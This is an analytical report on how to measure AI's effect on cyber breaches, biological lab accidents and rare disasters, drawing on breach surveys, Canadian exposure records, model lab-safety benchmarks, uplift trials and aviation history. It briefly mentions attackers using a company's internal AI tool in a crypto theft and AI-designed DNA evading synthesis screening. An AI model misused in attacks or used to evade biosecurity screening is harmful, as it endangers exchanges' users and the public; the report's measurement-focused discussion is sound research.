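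The weakest part of an AI system is often the software or services around the model. In IBM's survey, more than 20% of organizations reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were weaknesses in connected software and badly configured cloud services.

The most expensive case is the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The breach began in June 2026 and reached the computers of engineers who developed the exchange's digital wallets, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026). The attackers took the money within minutes on October 29. Binance says they used a fake job interview and one of the company's internal AI tools (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, November 2026).

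The importance of the AI tool is disputed. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

Although the AI tool was new, the theft may not have depended on it. Attackers who already controlled engineers' computers might have reached the wallets another way, in which case the AI's share of the $6.3 billion loss could be close to zero. If the tool had access that no engineer had, its share could be most of the loss. Binance could investigate by giving testers the same starting point in a copy of its network, with the AI tool switched off, and seeing whether they can reach the wallets. If they fail, that would be evidence that the tool mattered, though the real attackers had months to try.

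### Who gains from AI

AI may help defenders more than attackers because defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and a single patch can protect every user. deSouza (2026) predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that developers will build AI checks into their work and that code will become harder to exploit than ever. deSouza is chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells tools for such checks.

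*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's view that defenders already have the advantage, with advanced models more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Garrity said this in July, before Google's figures for the late summer, and warned that wider access to the models might change it.

The argument that AI favors attackers rests mainly on the time before those improvements reach everyone. Old software is still in use, organizations install patches slowly, and attackers need only one way in. deSouza accepts this too, calling the transition a "critical window of risk". Tenable fears that AI could find flaws faster than organizations can repair them. IBM's Suja Viswesan argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while breaches keep getting more expensive.

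The two sides disagree less about the direction of change than about how long the transition will last and how much damage it will do. Both depend partly on whether developers remove flaws faster than they add them. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and AI helps its makers find and repair 30% of the remaining ones each year. If new code adds 100 flaws a year, the number falls toward about 333. If AI also helps developers write much more code, and they add 400 flaws a year as a result, the number rises toward about 1,333. So defenders may not gain a long-run advantage, even if AI is very good at finding flaws.

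It also depends on how many machines never receive the patch. Some factory controllers run for decades and are difficult to update.

### What would settle the argument

The number of successful break-ins per 1,000 organizations per year is a better measure of security than the number of flaws, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. To measure this rate, researchers would need to follow a fixed group of organizations that report every year, even when they have had no break-ins.

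Researchers should also count losses, but one event can dominate an average. If 10,000 companies lose an average of $50,000 each, their losses total $500 million. If one of them lost another $500 million in a single theft, the average would double to $100,000, although the other companies would be no worse off. Researchers should therefore report the number of break-ins, the median loss, and the total with and without the largest cases.

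None of the figures from VulnCheck, Google, Mandiant, Verizon or IBM is such a rate. They show that attackers used more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and that some have automated work that used to need a skilled person. They don't show whether a typical organization became more likely to suffer a break-in or lost more money. Garrity may have been right about the first half of 2026 even if attackers have gained since, because the more alarming figures are also more recent. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, while Google's run to August, and the first fully automatic attack system Google reported appeared in the autumn.

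If 2% of companies suffer a break-in each year, reliably detecting a rise to 2.4% requires data on about 21,000 companies in each year compared. More companies are needed if a flaw in one supplier lets attackers into many of them at once. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party.

Researchers could randomize software instead of companies to find out how much of any change is due to AI. They would use AI to look for security flaws in a randomly chosen half of a large set of open-source programs, help the developers fix them, and then count break-ins through both halves for several years. Attackers might switch to the other half, so the researchers would also have to compare the total number of break-ins with earlier years.

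Insurers could supply the break-in rate sooner. They know how many companies they cover against cyberattacks, how many make a claim and how much each claim costs. Insured companies may be better protected than others, and insurers change their requirements over time, so analysts would have to follow companies whose coverage stayed the same.

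## Measuring accident risk in biological laboratories

Records of accidents in biological laboratories, unlike cyber insurers' claims data, seldom come with a measure of exposure, such as the number of workers or the hours they worked. Accident rates were therefore uncertain long before laboratories used AI.

### The record without AI

The accidents of most concern are infections of laboratory workers and escapes of microbes from the laboratory. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, found by searching journals, databases and online reports. Procedural errors, such as mishandling a sample or using the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. Needlestick injuries and spills each caused about 7%.

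The true number of infections is almost certainly higher than the 309 reported, but nobody knows by how much. One American outbreak among students and laboratory employees accounts for 109 of them, so the worldwide total would have been about a third lower if nobody had investigated it. The United States had 238 of the infections, probably because Americans investigate and publish more, not because their laboratories are so much more dangerous.

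Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the United States has no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, outside a program for certain especially dangerous agents, and federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that all earlier lists of these exposure events are incomplete, partly because they depend on laboratories to report their own.

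The American Federal Select Agent Program requires reports of possible releases. Its 2024 annual report lists 273 such reports, none of which led to illness. Its 2023 report lists 215, and one worker fell ill. Dividing these numbers by the 230 registered organizations would give a misleading rate, because unregistered laboratories also file reports.

Canada has some of the best figures, because every licensed facility must report when somebody is exposed to a regulated microbe or toxin. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people. The incidents led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. There were 1,052 active licenses, so the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licenses.

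A license is a crude unit of exposure because it can cover a small company or a large hospital laboratory. The rate was 11.5 per 1,000 licenses in private industry and 262 per 1,000 in public health laboratories. The public health laboratories may do more dangerous work, employ more people per license or report more diligently, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

These figures also show how a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The Canadian rate rose by 77% between 2022 and 2024, as chatbots were becoming common, but it was even higher in 2018, before researchers had chatbots. Tran and colleagues suggest that the recent rise came partly from the return to normal work after the pandemic and from greater familiarity with the reporting system.

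None of these records shows which laboratories used AI. The studies of laboratory AI described below measure test scores, hazards detected or tasks completed, and none compares a laboratory's accident rates before and after it adopted AI. Any estimate of AI's effect on laboratory accidents therefore relies on indirect evidence.

### Where AI could prevent accidents

Researchers already use language models to plan and improve experiments. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. The aim was to make the procedure more efficient, but a model could also check a plan for unsafe steps. Robots can take over work that puts people near a hazard, and cameras can check whether people are wearing protective equipment.

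The Canadian incident reports give a rough upper limit on what each use could prevent.

| Use of AI | Incidents it might prevent | Share of Canada's 71 incidents in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reviews written procedures | Procedures were wrong, missing or not followed | 38% |
| Robot handles needles and glass | Someone was pricked or cut | 24% |
| Camera checks protective equipment | Equipment was inadequate or failed | 23% |

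The shares overlap because one incident can have several causes. They also overstate how many incidents AI could prevent. A camera can detect a missing face shield but probably not a pinhole in a glove, and using a model to check that a procedure is good doesn't ensure that people follow it.

Software also screens orders for synthetic DNA, mainly to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them, so this screening should have little effect on needlestick injuries or spills. In 2025 researchers reported that DNA encoding some AI-designed proteins could pass the screening, and developers then updated the software to catch most of these sequences.

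### How well models recognize hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the test that Radpour criticized for treating AI as if it worked alone. It tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios set in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The best model answered 87% of the text-only questions correctly. In the scenarios, models had to list the hazards themselves, and the best score was 68%.

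The models scored higher on biology scenarios than on chemistry ones. On average, they found 70% of the most common hazards, such as a flammable liquid, but only 53% of the problems with how people were carrying out the work. Such procedural errors cause most laboratory infections, so the overall score may overstate how useful the models would be.

The scoring also favored long answers. GPT-4o-mini came first in listing hazards, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, but fell behind it when both had to list the same number of hazards. A long list is more likely to include the real danger, but a busy researcher is less likely to finish reading it.

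Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They had to spot the hazard, explain what could go wrong and plan a safe response, which sometimes meant refusing the task.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92% | 76% | 77% |
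| Safety score on open-ended questions | 87% | 54% | 53% |
| Danger level judged correctly in riskier tasks | 95% | 67% | 77% |

Companies have since released much stronger models, so the gap has probably narrowed. The test also covers laboratories in general, not just biological ones.

Much of the difficulty is in seeing the hazard. GPT-5.2 got 92% of the multiple-choice questions about reasoning right but only 69% of those about perception. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. It used 1,207 artificial pictures of laboratories because staging real hazards would be unsafe. Models judged the hazards well from a written description but much worse from the picture alone. Training two models to describe the objects before judging the danger nearly doubled their scores, and roughly tripled them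 on a small set of real pictures.

A camera system can do much better when it has only a few things to look for. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have had an accident. In data from one automated laboratory with three mobile robots, it spotted 97% of possible hazards. That is encouraging for equipment checks, but cameras can't see many biological hazards. Tran and colleagues found that exposures often happened when staff opened culture plates on an ordinary bench without knowing that the plates contained a more dangerous microbe. A camera could detect that nobody was using a safety cabinet, but it couldn't identify the microbe on the plate.

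### Automated laboratories

In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Workers can't prick a finger while a robot is handling the needle, but they still load samples, clean up and repair the machines. A fair count of accidents has to include those that happen during these jobs.

The robots can also create hazards or fail to notice them. *PREVENT* (2025) explains that the sensors on many mobile robots don't detect small objects such as dropped vials, contaminated gloves or spills. After dropping a vial, a robot might drive through the liquid and carry it across the room, when a person would usually stop. *Safe-SDL* (2026) focuses more on planning. A language model can write instructions that a robot can follow but that are physically dangerous, and a traditional laboratory relies on a person being there to object to them.

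*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a check before each run. Engineers write down limits, such as how much a container holds and which chemicals must not mix. A simulation then rejects any plan that breaks them, and scientists review steps that go wrong. Like the fixed shutdown limits in a chemical plant, this check has the advantage of not depending on the AI's judgment. But the simulation can enforce only the limits that engineers included, which may not cover a problem such as a leaking tube.

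These publications describe hazards and safeguards but do not include the accident data needed to calculate a rate. The Canadian system has categories for causes such as needles, spills and equipment, but none for robots or AI, so an accident in an automated laboratory would be hard to find in its records. A few sites without incidents would also be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, automated laboratories would need about 44 laboratory-years without an exposure incident to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher than Canada's average.

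### Can a weak model still help?

Radpour argues that even an AI too unreliable to work alone can reduce accidents as a second check, partly because a clumsy warning can still make someone stop and think. This is right in principle, but a chatbot that reviews plans probably offers only a modest benefit. Problems with written procedures contributed to 38% of the Canadian incidents. Suppose a model finds 53% of such problems, the average in LabSafety Bench for errors in how people work, and staff act on half of its warnings. If fixing the procedure always prevented the incident, incidents would fall by about 10%. But if people checked less because they relied on the AI, an 11% increase in the remaining incidents would cancel that gain.

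The AI also has to check at the right time. Human factors, which include cutting corners and lapses of concentration, contributed to 62% of the Canadian incidents. A model that only reviews the plan beforehand can't catch a mistake made during the work. A model monitoring the work through a camera might, but models have performed worst with cameras, except on narrow tasks.

If a researcher asks AI to design an experiment and then follows its instructions, the researcher is the only check on the plan, and the AI does not add a second one. Zhou and colleagues surveyed graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame and found that more than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details. More than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher on a five-point scale.

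Zhou and colleagues regard that trust as dangerous, while Radpour thinks it may be a sensible way to guard against people's own mistakes. The survey can't show which view is right, because a score of 3 is the middle of the scale and someone who gives it might still check every suggestion. It would be more informative to run a test like the one for hospitals, using plans with known hazards and AI comments that are sometimes wrong.

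### More people doing more work

AI can make each procedure safer and still lead to more accidents if it brings more people into the laboratory or lets each person do more procedures. Beginners make AI's effect harder to measure because they may have a different accident rate from experienced staff.

In this invented example, AI cuts the accident rate of both groups by a quarter, and beginners start doing six times as many procedures:

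| | Procedures before AI | Accidents before AI | Procedures with AI | Accidents with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 9,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 6.75 |
| Beginners | 1,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 13.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 12 | 15,000 | 20.25 |

The number of accidents rises by 69%, and the overall rate rises from 1.2 to 1.35 per 1,000 procedures, although everyone has become safer. An analyst who looked only at the overall figures would conclude that AI had made the work more dangerous.

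It is unclear whether beginners have more accidents. In Canada, 77% of the people affected in 2024 were technicians, with a median of 8.5 years of experience, while students made up 10%. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that in nine incidents that led to infections, most of the people affected were highly educated and experienced. But experienced people probably do most of the work with dangerous microbes. If students did 5% of the hours and had 10% of the exposures, their rate would be about twice that of everyone else.

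Recent trials offer some evidence on whether AI makes beginners more competent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, without human guidance and with low-risk materials.

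In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

On 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group, and the AI group grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

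In the trial, AI led more people to start the work and helped them get further, but it did not clearly make them more able to finish. If the same happened with dangerous materials, exposure would rise faster than skill, which could increase the risk of accidents. However, the trial measured success, not safety, and someone can fail at an experiment without endangering anybody.

A smaller study had a similar result on first attempts. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) observed ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with AI finished a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would appear about a quarter of the time. In early sessions,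 a version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version used in the main study did not seem to have this problem, but some of its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

The gains are much larger for work done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Such tests are probably better evidence of who will try laboratory work than of how safely they will do it, because manual skill still requires practice.

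Complete beginners may not be the main source of extra laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who starts working with bacteria might have good general habits but not know the precautions bacteria require. An accident record that listed only years of experience would not show this gap.

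The trials described by Hong et al. and others could also help to measure accidents. Their 153 participants worked roughly 22,600 hours in total, which gave the researchers the exposure figure that national records lack. If future trials also logged every spill, cut and torn glove, researchers could compare how often these happened per hour with and without AI.

### A study that could measure the effect

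Measuring the AI's effect directly would require a register in which many laboratories record every exposure incident and near miss, along with the hours worked, the type of work and the workers' experience. Door badge records or equipment bookings could supply most of the hours. After several months, once reporting had stabilized, the laboratories would start using the AI one group at a time, in random order. Researchers could then compare them with the laboratories still waiting, to separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period.

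The table estimates how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change. It uses Canadian rates, counts each license as one laboratory, and assumes a near miss every month. Half of the laboratory-years would be with AI and half without.

| Event | Rate per laboratory per year | Laboratory-years to detect a 50% reduction | Laboratory-years to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed infection | 0.0016 | 60,000 | 450,000 |
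| Exposure incident | 0.0675 | 1,400 | 10,500 |
| Near miss | 12 | 8 | 60 |

Laboratory infections are far too rare to be a practical measure of AI's effect on safety. Even if every licensed facility in Canada took part in a study, detecting a halving of the infection rate would take 57 years. Detecting a halving of the rate of exposure incidents would take about 16 months, but detecting a 20% reduction would take ten years.

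Near misses make the study feasible, but the figures in the bottom row are too optimistic because they were calculated as if every laboratory had the same rate. If laboratories' rates typically differ from the average by 50%, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 220 laboratory-years instead of 60. Comparing each laboratory with its own earlier record would lower that number, but adjusting for changes over time would offset part of the reduction. A reasonable plan would be to follow 120 laboratories for two years. They would have only about 16 exposure incidents between them, enough to detect a very large increase but not a moderate change.

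The laboratories would also have to report near misses far more often than they do now. Between 2016 and 2022, the Canadian system recorded 361 exposure incidents and 355 incidents without exposure, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada. If near misses are much more common than accidents, as is likely, most of them went unreported.

An AI may also detect near misses that people would overlook, so the register needs a measure that doesn't depend on the AI. Safety officers could inspect randomly chosen work sessions in every laboratory, using the same checklist before and after the AI is introduced. Reviewers who don't know which laboratories have the AI could then classify the reports.

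The researchers should publish near-miss rates both per hour worked and per laboratory, since AI may change how many hours people work. They should also report these rates separately for beginners and experienced staff, because a change in the mix of staff could otherwise hide a change in how safely each group works.

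## Estimating the risk of rare, very large accidents

Near misses are a good measure of the risk of disasters only if both have the same causes. Many safety managers have assumed they do since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, analyzed about 50,000 incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. This ratio is called the accident pyramid because it is drawn in layers, with the rarest events on top. If the ratio were fixed, an AI that halved near misses would also halve major accidents, and researchers could estimate that effect without waiting for a disaster.

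### Do fewer small accidents mean fewer disasters?

Minor and major accidents often have different causes. Non-slip flooring prevents falls in a refinery but doesn't make an explosion less likely. In the late 1980s Taubitz, then a safety director at General Motors, noticed that the dangers that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. But managers believed that nearly eliminating minor injuries would also eliminate deaths, and Taubitz found the pyramid "a huge barrier" to changing their minds. Manuele (2017) calls the belief a myth.

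Mining records partly support the pyramid. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether accidents in one year predicted a fatal accident in the next.

| One more of these events in a year | Odds of a fatal accident the next year | Odds after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
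|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 1.37 times as high |
| Injury that cost working days | 10% higher | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | 19% higher | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Big mines have more accidents of every kind, which helps explain why the effects shrink so much in the last column. Ordinary injuries, by far the most common events, no longer predict deaths there. Events without injury still predict deaths slightly, but these events are not trivial, because mines have to report only certain kinds, such as fires, explosions and roof falls. So the near misses most worth counting are probably those that could have killed somebody.

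These rules also change the shape of the pyramid. The mines reported 99,643 injuries that led to lost working days but only 22,140 events without injury, even though the layer of events without injury is supposed to be wider.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible link between construction companies' recordable injury rates and their death rates. Chance makes the injury rate so unstable that it might fail to predict deaths even if both had the same causes. To measure a rate of 1 injury per 200,000 hours to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work. The reported size of the dataset is also hard to believe, because more than 3 trillion hours over 17 years, from a collaboration with ten companies, would require about 88 million people working full time.

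Airlines are a more direct counterexample. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) reports that incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major American airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Better reporting may explain some of the doubling. From 1990 to early 1996, airlines with more nonfatal events had slightly lower death risks, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.34. The country had only about ten major airlines, so correlations this weak could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the pyramid.

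A fixed ratio is even less likely when a new technology removes some causes of accidents but not others. Warehouse robots, for example, were associated with fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones.

### What automation changed in aviation

Airlines have used automation for decades, and flying has become much safer. From 2018 to 2022, the risk of death was 1 per 13.7 million passenger boardings (Fortune, 2025). Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, so this figure doesn't show how much automation helped. The systems described here follow rules that engineers wrote and do not learn from data. They show how automation can change the mix of accidents, but not how often AI that does learn will fail.

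In the early 2000s, makers of small aircraft began replacing dials with computer screens, an arrangement known as a glass cockpit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, compared 5,516 aircraft with screens and 2,848 similar ones with dials, all built from 2002 to 2006. The two groups together had 266 accidents through 2008, 62 of them fatal, according to AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010). Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* gives each group's share of the accidents and its hourly accident rate.

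| | Screens | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100 aircraft, 2002–2008 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100 aircraft, 2002–2008 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

Aircraft with screens had less than half as many accidents per aircraft as those without, but they also flew fewer hours a year. Per hour flown, they had about as many accidents and more than twice as many fatal ones, although the fatal accident rates are based on small numbers.

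Much of the difference probably comes from how people used the aircraft. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), aircraft with dials did more flight training, where accidents tend to happen at low speed during takeoff or landing. Aircraft with screens made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments in poor visibility. Their pilots were also more experienced, which should have made them safer. According to *Report compares glass, analog panel safety*, from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, a later comparison of more than 20,000 aircraft found that screens had a "negligible" effect among similar models. AOPA has since removed that report without setting a date to republish it, so it deserves less weight.

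The screens did add a new kind of failure. In a 2007 accident in New Mexico, a blocked pitot tube, which measures air pressure, caused the screens to lose the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb together, and the display showed only that a computer had failed. With dials, the blockage would have affected only the airspeed reading. Every aircraft with the same screen design could fail in the same way.

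Collision-avoidance systems detect when two airliners are flying toward each other, then tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Midair collisions between airliners have become very rare since these systems spread in the 1990s. But the systems also made it possible for a crew to receive one order from the system and the opposite order from an air traffic controller. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when the system told a Russian crew to climb and a controller told them to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the other crew followed the system, so both descended, and 71 people died. Aircraft across the fleet used the same collision-avoidance logic, which sometimes failed to reverse its instructions when one crew did not comply. A later software version corrected this.

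Ground-warning systems alert crews who are about to fly into terrain. Early versions often gave too little time to react. AeroSafety World recounts how the pilots of TWA Flight 260 heard a warning bell in 1955, turned away from one cliff and hit another hidden in cloud. Since the 1990s, better systems have compared the aircraft's position with a stored map, and such crashes have become much rarer. The main drawback is false alarms. The whole fleet also relies on satellite navigation, and since 2023, fake GPS signals near war zones have set off false ground warnings on many airliners.

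One design fault put the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet at risk. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software called MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing expanded what the software could do and let it rely on a single sensor. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

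No reduction in other accidents offset those deaths. Boeing added MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like older 737s, partly so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training.

### A gain that one disaster could cancel

Suppose a technology has 100 small accidents a year, each costing one unit. AI halves them, saving 50 units a year, but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs *D* units:

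$$\text{net saving per year} = 50 - \frac{D}{1000}$$

The AI does more harm than good on average if the disaster costs more than 50,000 units.

The evaluator would see the saving within a year, because a fall from 100 accidents to 50 is too large to be due to chance. But by the rule of three, ruling out a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 years of operation without one. If the disaster would cost 20,000 units, the result depends on its probability:

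| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected cost per year | Net effect per year | Chance of 30 years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 units | 150 units worse | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 units | 30 units better | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 units | 48 units better | 99.7% |

Thirty years without a disaster would be unsurprising in any of these cases, so we can't tell from a clean record which one is true. Running the technology at more sites would help only if each site could have a separate disaster.

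The same problem can hide a benefit. If AI instead cut an existing yearly risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would save another 20 units a year on average, and nobody would see that in the accident record either.

### What analysts use instead

Precursor analysis estimates how close a near miss came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how likely damage to a reactor's core was, given what had already gone wrong. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The commission later estimated that this had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage. Adding up such probabilities and dividing by exposure gives a disaster rate:

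$$\text{estimated disaster rate} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{E}$$

If 100 plant-years include one near miss with a 2% chance of becoming a disaster and five with a 0.1% chance each, the expected number of disasters is 0.025, or one per 4,000 plant-years. The absence of disasters over the same period could show only that the rate was below about one per 33 plant-years.

The method works best when engineers know how reliable the remaining protections are. They can test how often a backup pump starts, but they rarely have a comparable figure for how often an AI that has misread one situation will misread the next.

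Even a useful estimate doesn't prevent an accident unless somebody acts on it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

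A fault tree works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the disaster can happen only when several protections all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. Suppose an AI controller causes a dangerous pressure rise once every ten years, the shutdown system fails one time in 1,000, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of an explosion is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a single maintenance mistake also disables both protections one time in 10,000, an explosion becomes 11 times as likely.

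Fault trees can reveal a weak safeguard before a plant opens. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that multiplying small probabilities gives a false sense of control, especially when the figures come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance. They also stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

A missing branch in a fault tree is a particular problem for AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The National Academies report that the car's software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. A fault tree that listed only broken cameras and failed brakes would have given this accident a probability of zero.

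When no single calculation is enough, a company can write a safety case, an argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Kasneci and Kasneci want safety cases for AI to combine test scores, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, evidence about its users, past incidents and a statement of the remaining risk. Outsiders can then challenge each step of the argument.

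However, the company that writes a safety case usually wants approval and may choose evidence that supports it. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued that MCAS had already worked in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against the safety case. For an AI system, the reviewer also has to check whether the argument still holds after each update.

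Operators can also pool their data to find problems that each of them rarely sees. By 2010, airlines accounting for more than half of European traffic, 67 in all, were sending incident reports to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, according to AeroSafety World. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, modeled on one in American aviation.

Pooling data from several operators adds little evidence about a flaw that could affect them all at once if they all run the same AI. Enlarging a single fleet has the same limitation. Pooling also can't recover events that nobody reported. For example, the NTSB found several cockpit screen malfunctions that operators were not required to report to the FAA.

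### Does AI make organizations worse at catching mistakes?

All four methods depend on people noticing problems and acting on them. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that AI may weaken people's ability to do this. One reason is automation complacency, which may persist because an AI's serious errors are too rare to correct it. An organization can also keep a human reviewer in name but give them too little time, information or authority to overrule the AI.

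Fewer mistakes can still lead to more harm if people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an organization makes 1,000 serious mistakes a year and catches 99% of them, so 10 get through. AI cuts the mistakes to 500, but people now catch only 97%, so 15 get through. The gain disappears once the share they catch falls to 98%.

Barkett and colleagues see a similar danger inside companies that develop AI. They argue that each release without a disaster makes the next release easier to approve, even if the new system is more capable and has different risks.

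Their historical examples also support the reply that people fail in correlated and unnoticed ways without AI. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented damage to the seals in its booster rockets, but NASA treated each safe flight as evidence that such damage was acceptable. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had become used to handling small problems informally, and important information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. In both cases many people shared the same habits, so another colleague who shared them might not have helped.

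AI should therefore be compared with organizations as they are now, including the problems they fail to notice. A program that reads every maintenance report might detect a pattern spread across ten departments, but it might also dismiss the same warning in all ten. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how organizations drift toward failure, not how often, so the cases can't show whether AI makes such drift more common.

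An organization can test its ability to catch mistakes by planting harmless errors in its work before and after it introduces AI. For each error, it would record whether anyone noticed, how long that took, and whether the warning reached someone with the power to stop the work. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking how many planted errors reviewers find, because approval records alone are ambiguous. If reviewers approve 99% of an AI's recommendations unchanged, the AI may be very good, or the reviewers may no longer be reading the recommendations.
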